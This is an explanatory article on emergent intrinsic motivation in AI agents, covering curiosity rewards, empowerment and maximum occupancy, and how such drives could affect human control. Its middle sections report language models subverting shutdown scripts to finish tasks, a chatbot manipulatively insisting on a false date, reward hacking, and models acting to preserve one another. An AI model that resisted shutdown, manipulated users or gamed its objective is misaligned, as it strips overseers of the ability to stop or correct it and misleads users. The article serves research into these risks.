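# Emergent intrinsic motivation in AI agents and its effect on human control

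## The basic concepts: agents, rewards and intrinsic motivation

Emergent intrinsic motivation is an artificial agent's stable tendency to seek or avoid something that nobody specified. An agent is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a program that plays a video game or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Its designers normally give it an objective, such as a score to raise or a task to finish. The agent may also come to seek energy, keep its options open or resist shutdown, even though none of these is part of the objective. These tendencies arise from interactions among the objective, the agent's body, its training and its surroundings. Researchers in AI safety, who work to prevent harm from AI systems, study them mainly because they could affect people's ability to stop or redirect an agent.

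"Reward" and "policy" are terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. "Intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, and its meaning changed when computer scientists adopted it.

### The loop of observation, action and reward

In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) describes the standard reinforcement learning set-up as a loop that runs in discrete time steps. At each step the agent senses the state of its environment and acts, and the action influences the next state. A component Barto calls the critic then sends the agent a number, the reward, which scores how well the agent is doing. The learning algorithm uses these rewards to strengthen or weaken behaviour.

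A gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, gives the terms some substance. Take a floor of three rows and four columns. A delivery robot starts in the first square of the middle row, and a parcel lies in the last square of that row. The state is the square the robot occupies (in richer environments an agent observes only part of the state), and the possible actions are moves of one square up, down, left or right. The robot receives a reward of 10 when it reaches the parcel, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. In the top row, third square along, there is a pit from which the robot cannot climb out. The pit is an absorbing state: a state that the agent cannot leave. Destruction and permanent shutdown are absorbing states too. (Formally so is the end of a successful run, except that the robot has collected its reward on the way in.)

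A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. Here it could be a table with an arrow for each square; in a large modern system it is a neural network. The agent's aim is to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the straight route to the parcel takes three moves and yields 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. A detour through the bottom row takes five moves and yields 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56, so the best policy is to take the straight route.

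Suppose the square beside the pit is icy, so that one time in five a robot leaving it slides in. The expected return of the straight route drops to 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48, slightly less than that of the detour, so the best policy is to take the detour. The pit gives a reward of 0, like an empty square, and the robot avoids it only because it can't reach a parcel from inside. The avoidance also depends on how heavily future rewards are discounted. With γ = 0.8, the icy route is worth 5.12 and the detour about 4.10, so the best policy is to cross the ice.

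Many agents start learning before they receive the final reward. Barto explains that they learn to predict the return, and a rise in the prediction then acts as a reward itself. For example, a square next to the parcel comes to reinforce the move that led there. Psychologists had found the same pattern in animals. When a neutral stimulus repeatedly precedes food, it acquires some of food's power to reinforce. They call this secondary reinforcement, and for a while they hoped it would also explain curiosity.

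### Intrinsic motivation in psychology

*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes two theories that dominated the study of motivation in the mid-twentieth century. Behaviourists held that behaviour is a function of external rewards and punishments. Drive theorists, following Clark Hull, added that events reward an animal by reducing a physiological need such as hunger, thirst or pain. In Hull's view, animals pursue everything else because they have come to associate it with reducing these needs, a process called secondary reinforcement.

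Some animals did not behave this way. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles without food or any other explicit reward. In related experiments, which Barto also describes, hungry rats explored unfamiliar spaces before eating, rats crossed electrified grids to reach new places, and monkeys pressed a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Secondary reinforcement explains this behavior poorly. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to associate exploring with food. A secondary reinforcer also loses its effect unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the opportunity to explore stays attractive without being paired with a primary reward.

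Harlow and his colleagues postulated a "manipulation drive", and others proposed drives for activity or exploration. Robert White objected in 1959 that this stretched the concept of a drive too far. Exploration meets no bodily need and has no clear point of satisfaction, and an animal that seeks out novelty raises the supposed drive, whereas Hull's theory required the animal to lower it. White preferred to group these behaviours under competence, meaning effective interaction with the environment, and called the underlying urge effectance motivation. When an animal has no pressing bodily need, it tries out what it can make happen and so learns skills that it can later use in many ways.

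Edward Deci and Richard Ryan built on White's work in their self-determination theory. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, Ryan and Deci (2000) define intrinsic motivation as doing something because it is inherently interesting or enjoyable, and extrinsic motivation as doing it because it leads to a separable outcome. The same act can be motivated either way. For example, one student may do homework out of curiosity and another to win a parent's approval. They argue that intrinsic motivation depends on people's needs for competence and for autonomy, the sense that their actions are their own.

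Deci's 1971 experiments gave psychologists a way to measure intrinsic motivation. In the first, 24 people assembled three-dimensional puzzles over three sessions. In the second session only, Deci offered one group a dollar for each puzzle they solved. During a break in the first and third sessions, the experimenter left the room, and Deci recorded how long each person kept working on the puzzles when magazines were available and nobody seemed to be watching. This time fell in both groups, but it fell further in the group that had received money. A field experiment with two four-person teams of headline writers at a college newspaper had a similar result. In a third experiment, praise did not have this effect.

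Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the first experiment was underpowered and its result only marginally significant. Ryan and Deci cite a later meta-analysis, which they co-wrote, in which nearly every kind of expected, tangible reward for task performance undermined intrinsic motivation. They also acknowledge that the issue "has been hotly debated". If they are right, most theorists before Deci were wrong to assume that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation simply add up in people.

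### Artificial curiosity

In machine learning they usually do add up, quite literally. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed an agent with a world model, a module that predicts what the agent will observe after each action. A further module estimates how reliable those predictions are. After every step the system updates both modules, calculates how much the estimated reliability has changed, and adds the change to whatever reward arrives from outside:

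total reward = external reward + change in the reliability of the world model's predictions

An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises the discounted sum of rewards. The agent therefore gains by going where its predictions are improving, and the extra reward there disappears once it has learned all it can. Schmidhuber rewarded improvement rather than error because an earlier version, which rewarded wrong predictions, would have drawn the agent towards pure noise.

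He tested the design in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. The model's error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. This is a large gain, but random exploration is a weak baseline, the world was tiny, and he measured the quality of the model rather than success at any task a user might set. Still, the experiment showed that curiosity needs only an extra term in the reward, not special machinery. He called this term "reinforcement" in the 1991 paper and "intrinsic reward" when looking back on his early systems (Schmidhuber, 2010).

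Barto and his colleagues followed White in giving priority to competence, and from 2004 onwards they built agents that use intrinsic reward to learn reusable skills. Barto defends this emphasis by claiming that control, rather than prediction, played the dominant role in the evolution of cognition. A weather forecast, for example, is useful because it leads people to carry an umbrella, even though nobody can control the weather. Schmidhuber would instead treat control as a by-product of the effort to predict better, and Barto leaves open which view is right.

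By the mid-2000s there were enough such proposals to need classifying. In *What is Intrinsic Motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) tried to restate the psychological theories in terms of reinforcement learning. They found that many could not be restated this way, judging them "not operational and even sometimes inconsistent", and instead proposed a typology based on how a program computes the reward. According to a later survey, *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, knowledge-based systems derive the reward from how well the agent can model its environment, so Schmidhuber's agent falls in this class. Competence-based systems derive it from how well the agent can do things, for instance from its progress on a skill it is practising.

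Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, defines intrinsic motivations by their function, as processes that can drive an agent to acquire knowledge and skills when no extrinsic motivation is at work. Extrinsic motivations lead animals to obtain material resources such as food, and lead robots to accomplish their users' goals. Eating benefits an animal immediately, whereas what an animal or robot learns by exploring becomes useful later, if at all. Hunger also returns, while interest in a particular object tends to disappear permanently once there is nothing left to learn about it.

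The delay makes an intrinsic motivation hard to evaluate, so Baldassarre suggests dividing the agent's life into two phases. In a robotics competition that followed this plan, a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper first played with some objects without any goal or reward. The organisers then asked it to reproduce particular arrangements of those objects. During the first phase the robot does nothing its user has asked for, but the user tolerates this because the skills it learns should be useful later.

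### The shift in meaning

Ryan and Deci use "intrinsic" to describe a person's reason for acting. In machine learning, the word usually describes where a reward is computed. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, such as the novelty of what it observes or the progress of its learning, while an extrinsic reward comes from an outcome in the world that someone outside the agent wants. Neither definition specifies who chose the reward. Schmidhuber chose the curiosity reward in his own system and wrote it into the same line of the algorithm as the external reward. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types*, a more recent paper on robot learning, calls reward modelled as intrinsic motivation "an example of an engineered reward".

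An agent that is "intrinsically motivated" in the technical sense has not necessarily chosen its own ends. Suppose the programmer gives the gridworld robot 2 extra points whenever its memory shows that it has entered a square for the first time. The robot will now tour much of the floor before it picks up the parcel, and an onlooker might well call it curious, but the programmer specified the touring directly. An agent with only extrinsic reward may still acquire tendencies that its designers never wrote down. The robot's detour round the ice is an example, since the only reward there is extrinsic and no line of code tells the robot to stay away from the pit. Deciding which of these tendencies should count as emergent takes further tests.

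Where a reward is computed is only a loose criterion for whether it is intrinsic. Barto points out that the "agent" of reinforcement learning is only the part of an animal or robot that learns from reward, and that the critic, which computes the reward, is also inside the body. Strictly, then, every reward signal is internal, even the one that follows a pat on the head, while curiosity usually needs something outside the body. He concludes that rewards lie on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. Baldassarre also considers the word "intrinsic" misleading, because it suggests "internal", but keeps using it out of respect for tradition. For most purposes, it is enough to ask what a reward is computed from and, separately, who decided to compute it.

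### Controllability

Controllability is the ability of people to stop, correct and redirect an agent. In the gridworld, an operator stops the robot by halting it halfway across the floor, corrects it by changing its reward or policy after a mistake, and redirects it by sending it to a different square. An agent may allow one of these and not another. A robot with a working stop button and a policy that no one can alter is easy to stop and impossible to correct. (Control engineers use the same word for a different property, roughly whether some sequence of inputs can bring a system to any desired state.)

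White's competence concerns an agent's control over its surroundings, rather than people's control over the agent. Reinforcement learning requires a good deal of this control, since an agent can raise its return only by influencing which states come next, and the people who supervise an agent are part of its surroundings. The two forms of control need not conflict. A robot that moves skilfully may also be easier to send somewhere new. But if an operator shuts the robot down for good before it reaches the parcel, its return is 0, the same as if it had fallen into the pit. Whether the robot tries to avoid the operator depends on whether its actions can affect the shutdown and whether training has produced a policy that takes advantage of this.

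## What makes a motivation emergent rather than engineered

A motivation is engineered if a designer specified its content through a reward, a rule or an instruction, and emergent if nobody did. Knowing whether a reward is intrinsic is not enough to tell the two apart.

### Where the reward comes from and who fixed the tendency

Researchers sometimes confuse "intrinsic" with "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, give the example of a child who loves tennis, dislikes cycling, and rides a bicycle to the tennis court. The motivation to cycle is internal because it comes from within the child, but it is also extrinsic because the ride is only a means to play tennis. The 2022 survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* describes hunger as internal but extrinsic too, because the stimulus arises in the body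 while the outcome that matters comes from the environment.

Researchers disagree about which motivations count as intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan, following the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, count a motivation as intrinsic only if it depends on comparing pieces of information with each other, regardless of their meaning. Novelty and surprise qualify, but a reward for a full battery does not, because defining it requires knowing that a particular sensor measures energy. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, requires only that the reward be based solely on what the agent observes during its lifetime, so a reward based on a battery reading would qualify.

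On either definition, it helps to ask separately whether the reward is computed inside or outside the agent, and whether a designer or the interaction fixed what the agent tends towards. "Agent" here means the whole machine, including the critic that computes its rewards.

Suppose that a computer at the depot sends the gridworld robot its 10 points when it reaches the parcel. This reward comes from outside the robot, while the bonus for entering new squares comes from inside, since the robot works it out from its own memory. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes a less obvious case from earlier work, in which robots had a reward called predictive information, the amount of information that a robot's past sensor readings carry about the next one. The reward produced a wide range of behaviours, which depended on the robot's body and its environment.

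| | A designer fixed the tendency | The interaction fixed the tendency |
|---|---|---|
| The reward comes from outside the agent | The robot heads for the parcel, where the depot's computer awards 10 points. | The same robot keeps off the icy square beside the pit, although no reward refers to ice or pits. |
| The agent computes the reward itself | The robot tours the floor because its programmer added a bonus for new squares. | Robots with a reward for predictive information develop different behaviours in different bodies and places. |

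A curiosity bonus is therefore intrinsic but engineered. The two tendencies in the top row belong to one robot with one reward, so "emergent" has to describe a tendency, not a whole agent. Whether a tendency is emergent also depends on how specifically we describe it. The programmer who wrote the curiosity bonus specified a preference for new squares, but if the robot always visits the bottom row first because of where the walls are, that habit is emergent.

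### Three tests

The specification test is to check whether any reward, rule or instruction names the tendency. This is easy to do in a gridworld, but people disagree about what it means if none does. The roboticist Luc Steels described a robot with two simple behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, which together made it travel alongside walls. He called the wall-following emergent because the robot neither sensed nor used its distance from the wall as a category of its own. An observer needed a new concept to describe what it did.

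Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, reject this verdict. They also look for a gap between the designer's language for the parts and an observer's language for the whole, but they add a requirement of surprise, meaning that an observer who knows the design must find the link between the two hard to see. Steels's robot fails this requirement because anyone who knows its two behaviours can easily work out that it will follow walls. They accept Langton's ant, a simulated ant that repaints each square it lands on and turns left or right according to the square's colour. After thousands of moves, it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern that extends indefinitely in one direction.

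Their requirement of surprise makes emergence depend on the observer, as they acknowledge. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules passed their test in 1987, but might fail it now that the technique is common in computer graphics, even though the birds' program has not changed. Surprise matters to anyone who supervises a machine, since people seldom prepare for what they don't expect. But Steels's criterion is more useful for sorting motivations, because it separates what a designer wrote from what an observer knows.

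The environment test keeps the reward fixed and changes the surroundings. If the ice melts, the straight route is the better one again. A robot that continues to learn will abandon the detour and still fetch the parcel, which shows that the detour depended on the ice. The test does not work on a robot with a frozen policy, because it would keep taking the detour even after the floor had dried.

Belikov proposes a more ambitious experiment along these lines. Agents with intrinsic rewards can settle into a stable pattern of behaviour and stop exploring. He suggests placing them in an environment where resources are too limited to sustain these patterns, to test whether they start exploring again. The agents would keep the same reward, so any new behaviour would be due at least partly to the limited resources. He does not yet report a result.

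In the removal test, researchers take the reward away and check whether the tendency persists. Deci applied it to people by measuring how long they kept working on a puzzle after the payments stopped. In a machine, the result again depends on whether learning continues. A frozen policy runs without a reward, so everything it has learned will persist, whether or not its designers specified it. If learning continues, nothing maintains a habit that was useful only for earning the reward.

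Animals and people complicate the removal test further. Barto describes an experiment in which rats learned to run down an alley for food while they were hungry. When the experimenter tested them after they had eaten, they ran more slowly at once, before they could have learned that the food was now less rewarding. One psychological theory explains this with a product:

central motive state = internal state × incentive factor

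When an animal seeks food, the food is the incentive factor, and its effect depends on how hungry the animal is. The tendency to seek it can therefore fade even if the reward hasn't changed. Rewards can also alter the motivation that a test is meant to measure, as Deci's experiments suggested. For example, someone who stops working on a puzzle when they are no longer paid may have enjoyed it before any payment was offered.

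The three tests can give different answers because they measure different things. The specification test concerns the history of the design, the environment test shows whether a tendency depends on the surroundings, and the removal test shows whether it can outlast the reward. The robot's detour is unspecified, changes with the floor, and is no longer supported once the reward is removed. A hard-coded rule is specified and persists without any reward, so persistence alone cannot show that a tendency is emergent. Whether a tendency counts as emergent depends on whether it was specified. The other two tests help locate its cause and identify what people would have to change.

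### Incentives, drives and goals

A situation gives an agent an incentive when some action would score better on the agent's objective, whether or not the agent takes it. A drive is the agent's own tendency towards some outcome across many situations. Before training starts, the gridworld robot already has an incentive to avoid the ice, because the detour has the higher expected return. It has no drive to do so, since an untrained policy moves more or less at random. Training creates the drive, and if someone then freezes the policy and the ice melts, the robot keeps that drive even though the incentive is gone.

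A goal, unlike a drive, is an outcome that the agent represents in some form and uses to select its actions. A robot fetching a parcel can avoid a pit by following a table that gives a direction for each position, without representing the pit. Another robot might simulate every route and reject those that end in the pit. Avoiding the pit would then be an instrumental goal, pursued because it helps the robot reach the parcel. The two robots may take the same path on a familiar floor, but if someone puts a barrier across that path, only the second can be expected to find another safe route. So people who want to block an unwanted behaviour need to know which kind of mechanism produces it.

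In *Intrinsic drives and extrinsic misuse*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI, Steinhardt (2023) writes about drives rather than goals because a system can have large effects without aiming at them. He defines a drive as a coherent pattern of behaviour that pushes a system or its environment towards some outcome or set of outcomes. A drive may operate only part of the time, and other drives can counteract it. An unwanted drive is one that nobody explicitly built into the system and that has undesired consequences. Steinhardt calls it an unwanted behaviour when a chatbot invents a fact, and an unwanted drive when the chatbot insists on the invention and tries to convince a sceptical user.

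Steinhardt describes two ways unwanted drives arise. One is reward hacking, in which a system pursues the goal it was given at the expense of the goal its designers meant. For example, a neural network given the goal of raising traffic speed on a highway blocked the on-ramps, which made the highway faster but traffic as a whole worse. The designers had specified highway speed, but the ramp blocking arose from how that objective interacted with the road network.

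A motivation can also emerge when a system learns a skill as part of a larger task and then uses it where it serves no purpose. Cats evolved to hunt because hunting helped them survive, and well-fed domestic cats still kill birds. Steinhardt suspects something similar happened to Sydney, a chatbot Microsoft released in early 2023, which persistently and manipulatively tried to persuade a user that the year was 2022. He suggests that a useful drive to combat misinformation may have combined with examples of manipulation in the training text. This is a conjecture about a few conversations, and plain imitation of online quarrels might also explain them. He acknowledges that emergent drives are hard to study systematically because they appear only in long dialogues.

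He does not expect every drive to grow without limit. Thirst stops when a person has drunk enough, but fear and ambition can continue indefinitely. He argues that varied training should limit most of a model's drives, because a drive that crowded out other useful behaviour would reduce the reward. There are three exceptions. Some drives are useful almost everywhere, so training never limits them. Later training on a narrow task may remove a limit that earlier training had imposed. And a drive that is rarely active in training may go uncorrected if it helps when it is active. For example, a drive to stop the spread of harmful information might help a model refuse dangerous requests during training and then lead it to threaten users after release.

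Steinhardt's term "unwanted" combines two conditions: nobody built the drive in, and people dislike the result. But a drive can emerge without people disliking it. If a delivery robot learned on its own to avoid pits, for example, few owners would complain.

### Sources of emergent motivation

Researchers have proposed at least five sources of emergent motivation. A general objective, such as predictive information, can produce specific habits that depend on an agent's body and surroundings. Selection can give later generations evolved rewards and other tendencies that helped their ancestors reproduce, although no organism need explicitly want to spread its genes, as an essay from Human Progress points out. Some means, such as energy, are useful for so many goals that agents with different objectives may pursue them. Training strengthens behaviour that led to reward, but does not necessarily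 make the agent pursue reward itself. A language model may also imitate motives found in human text, which is one explanation Fortune (2026) reports for experiments in which AI models acted to preserve one another.

### A thermostat, a robot vacuum and a shutdown script

By Steinhardt's definition, a thermostat has a drive, since it pushes a room towards a set temperature, but that drive is engineered. Opening a window makes the heating run for longer without changing the target, so the environment test has to look at the outcome a system tends towards rather than at its individual actions. Suppose the thermostat hangs just above the radiator, so that it always switches the heating off early and the far corner of the room stays cold. Nobody specified the cold corner, which results from the interaction of the device and the room. But it is a side effect rather than an emergent motivation,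 because nothing in the thermostat responds to the corner's temperature or would act to keep it low. If side effects like this counted, the term would cover any regular consequence of a machine.

A robot vacuum is a closer case. The psychologist Peter J. Marshall uses this example in an essay about AI and survival, summarised by the Romanian news site Digi24. When its battery runs low, the vacuum returns to its charger, recharges and resumes cleaning. Marshall observes that nobody considers this a threat to humanity, because the behaviour is simple and the designers built it in. The answers to the two questions above are that the signal comes from inside the machine and that a designer specified the tendency.

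A second vacuum might have no charging rule. It learns by trial and error, and its only reward is one point for every gram of dust it collects. If it collects a gram a minute, a full battery lasts 50 minutes and recharging takes 30, then a vacuum that never recharges collects 50 grams in a four-hour shift and then stops. One that returns to the charger each time has time for three rounds of cleaning and collects 150 grams. With enough practice the second vacuum will probably learn to return as well, and someone watching the two machines could not tell them apart.

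The tests can tell the two vacuums apart. Suppose someone starts swapping in a fresh battery just before the old one runs out. The first vacuum's rule will still send it to the charger whenever the battery is low. The second, if it continues to learn, will stop going there, because the trips now take up cleaning time and gain nothing. If someone removes the reward for dust, the first vacuum carries on as before because its rule never depended on a reward, while the second no longer has anything to maintain its habit. The engineered tendency is the more persistent one here, so treating persistence as the mark of an emergent motive would mislabel both machines.

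The hardest case is an agent that interferes with a shutdown script, a small program that switches the agent off. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports that some language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. People had asked the models to do the task, but nobody had specified resistance. This looks like the robot's detour round the ice, where an instruction to reach one outcome creates an incentive to avoid another.

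The environment test is hard to apply here because a written prompt is part of what a language model observes and also tells it what to do. Changing the prompt may therefore change the objective as well as the environment. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that one model stopped resisting shutdown when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. This is good evidence that the model had been trying to finish the task, but it does not show how the model would behave if it had acquired some other objective in training. The experiments show a response to an incentive, and researchers would need to find that response across many different situations before calling it a drive.

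Marshall concludes that an unfinished task can be enough to make an AI system resist shutdown, and that this resistance shouldn't automatically count as self-preservation. He points out that a rabbit constantly rebuilds its own body, even the gut lining that absorbs its food. An AI system depends on infrastructure that other people designed around it, so staying switched on is not the same as staying alive. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is more sceptical, and argues that tales of AI developing a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models. Both are reasonable warnings against treating a program as an animal. But an emergent motivation doesn't require a will to survive, just as the second vacuum doesn't need one to find its charger. Marshall also accepts that resistance to shutdown can be dangerous without such a will.

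### Whether every motive traces back to a designer

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) entirely rejects the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and that people can therefore always intervene in what it does. One could make a similar objection that every motive of an artificial agent is engineered, because people chose the reward, the training method and usually the environment. Wiener's example is a checkers program. Its programmer chose the factors it could consider, such as the number of pieces gained or lost, but the program adjusted the weight of each factor by studying past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer.

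Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program at IBM, replied in the journal *Science* four months later. He insisted that a machine has no will and that its apparent intentions are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these, following rules specified by the programmer" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

Samuel is right about the causes. The robot does avoid the pit because its programmer wanted a parcel delivered. But a designer can cause a tendency, and even foresee it, without specifying it. Steels could have predicted that his robot would follow walls, although he never wrote a rule for it. Wiener describes the reverse case, in which the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production got what he specified, but went bankrupt because he learned too late that he should have stopped six months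 earlier. Natural selection caused rabbits to run from foxes, but, as Marshall notes, it does not give any individual rabbit an instruction to stay alive. If "engineered" covered everything a designer causes, it would cover every tendency of every artificial agent and would no longer distinguish the first vacuum from the second.

The distinction matters because engineers correct the two kinds of tendency differently. An engineer who wants the first vacuum to stop recharging can find the rule and delete it. The second vacuum has no such rule, so the engineer has to change its reward, surroundings or training, which may disturb other behaviors. Predicting what either machine will do helps only if the prediction comes in time. Wiener conceded that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but he worried that a fast machine could finish its task long before then.

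Some motivations are partly emergent and partly engineered. Suppose that a company trains a hundred vacuums without a charging rule and sells copies of the one that returns to its charger most reliably. No engineer specified the habit, but the company chose it, and the more a habit depends on such choices, the more engineered it is. Even when a dangerous habit is emergent, a company that could easily have foreseen it is responsible for failing to look for it.

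## Empowerment and path occupancy: general objectives that produce specific drives

The vacuum cleaner learned to return to its charger because collecting dust earned it points. Some researchers instead give an agent no task, only a general objective such as having as many options as possible. In simulations, such agents look for food, avoid danger and move about in ways that resemble play. The objective is engineered, but food and danger are not part of it. Those drives arise from the combination of the objective, the agent's body and its environment.

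### Entropy and mutual information

These objectives rely on two quantities from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is. The usual unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If an outcome has probability p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. For N equally likely outcomes this comes to log₂ N, so four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has none.

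Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. If A is an agent's action and S′ is what it observes next, then

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

The first term is the uncertainty about the next observation before the action is known, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. Suppose the gridworld robot moves in one of four directions at random. An onlooker has 2 bits of uncertainty about its next square, and learning the action removes all of it, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the robot's wheels jam and conveyor belts in the floor carry it in a random direction, its next square is just as uncertain, but learning the action removes none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.

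### Empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of how much an agent could influence what it later observes. The paper was motivated by the observation that animals and people seek many things that are useful for almost any purpose. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person do more things, and good Othello players try to keep many moves available. Someone who doesn't yet know what to do can reasonably aim for situations like these.

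To put a number on this, they borrowed the idea of channel capacity, which is the most information that a communication channel such as a noisy telephone line can carry. They treated the agent's next n actions as the message and its sensor reading after those actions as the received signal:

empowerment(s) = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ)

The maximum is over every possible way of choosing actions, so empowerment depends on the agent's situation and not on what the agent does there. A person standing still in an open field is as empowered as one running across it. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) accordingly treats empowerment as a measure of possibility rather than reward.

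Only influence the agent can perceive counts toward its empowerment. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

When every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. On the delivery robot's floor, without the parcel or the ice, the four moves from the second square of the middle row lead to four different squares, so the robot's one-step empowerment there is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two moves lead to neighbouring squares and the other two bump into walls and leave the robot where it was, so there are three different results and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.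 In the pit, every action has the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0.

A robot that always moves to the neighbouring square with the highest empowerment will leave the corners and never enter the pit. It also has an incentive to avoid ice, even without the reward it risked losing on the ice when it had a parcel to deliver. If ice makes one in five attempts to leave the square beside the pit end in the pit, the robot's actions there have less reliable results, and the square's empowerment falls from 2 bits to about 1.38.

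Klyubin and colleagues tried the measure in an infinite gridworld where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. In five steps it could reach 61 squares, which gave it 5.93 bits of empowerment wherever it stood. When they added a box that the agent couldn't move, its empowerment fell to as little as 5.86 bits nearby, because the box put a few squares out of reach. When the agent could push the box, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because it could now choose where both it and the box ended up. An agent with no sensor for the pushable box had 5.93 bits everywhere. An agent that moved to increase its empowerment would therefore avoid a box it couldn't move and approach one it could sense and push, although the formula is the same in both cases and has no term for boxes.

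In *Empowerment*, a review of the early research, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) equate a complete loss of empowerment with the agent's death and conclude that maximising empowerment provides "a natural drive for death aversion". They distinguish it from curiosity because an agent with high empowerment has no reason to explore, even when it barely knows its surroundings. They also suggest that evolution has produced animals that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal, though they acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* mentions some evidence from studies of people, who associated low empowerment with frustration during a control task and performed better when their empowerment was high. This suggests that people like being in control, which other theories of motivation would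 also predict.

The original 2005 definition of empowerment fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance and counts only the last observation. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the empowerment of a human rather than a robot. Its definition lets each action depend on what the human has observed so far and counts every state along the way. This suits anyone who can react to events, such as a pedestrian who waits to see which way a cyclist will turn.

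### The maximum occupancy principle

Empowerment rewards having options, whether or not the agent uses them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (2024), propose an objective that rewards using them. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to make its future sequences of actions and states as varied as possible. They reverse the usual relationship between food and movement, so that an animal eats in order to keep moving. The value of a state s is

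V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Here E is the average over possible futures, t counts steps from now, and γ is the discount factor. H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of the state that follows. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. In most of their simulations α is 1 and β is 0, so only the variety of the agent's actions counts.

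They chose entropy because they wanted a measure in which rarer paths count for more, small changes in probability make small differences, and the value of a path is the sum of the values of its parts. They prove that entropy is the only measure that meets these conditions.

Suppose a robot can choose freely among four actions at every step, for ever, with γ = 0.9. If it chooses at random, each step contributes 2 bits, and the total is

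2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9² × 2 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 bits

In an absorbing state such as the pit, the robot can only stay, so the entropy of its choice is 0 at every step and the value of the pit is 0. (Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues use natural logarithms, which turn 20 bits into 13.9 units but don't change the comparison.) The robot therefore has a reason to stay alive, even though nobody rewarded it for surviving.

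The strength of this drive depends on how far ahead the robot looks. When β is 0 and each action has only one possible result, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power γV(s′), where s′ is the next state. Suppose the robot is beside the pit and its three other moves all lead to open floor. With γ = 0.9, the open floor is worth 20 bits, so each safe move has a weight of 2¹⁸, or 262,144, while the move into the pit has a weight of 1. The robot jumps in about once in 786,000 moves. With γ = 0.5, the open floor is worth 4 bits and each safe move has a weight of 4, so the robot jumps in once in 13 moves.

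A similar calculation shows why the robot would seek energy. Suppose its battery will last for three more moves and the charger is three squares away along a single route. Wandering freely until the battery dies is worth 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 = 5.42 bits. Going straight to the charger leaves no choice for three moves, but if the robot can then choose freely among four actions at every move forever, the trip is worth 0.9³ × 20 = 14.58 bits. An agent whose only objective is variety will therefore go straight to the charger when its battery is low, which makes its behavior very predictable.

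### What the simulations found

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared their occupancy agent with agents that maximised a reward. Reward-maximising agents tend to repeat themselves, so the researchers made them act at random just often enough to give them about the same average lifetime as the occupancy agent. Any remaining difference in behaviour therefore can't simply reflect one agent living longer.

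The first environment was a gridworld of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent with none left could not move. Over runs of 50,000 steps, the occupancy agent stocked up on food and visited all four rooms. The reward agent, which sought food, spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved purely at random died before seeing much of the arena. When the occupancy agent was low on energy, it headed for food with almost no variation, as expected from the charger calculation.

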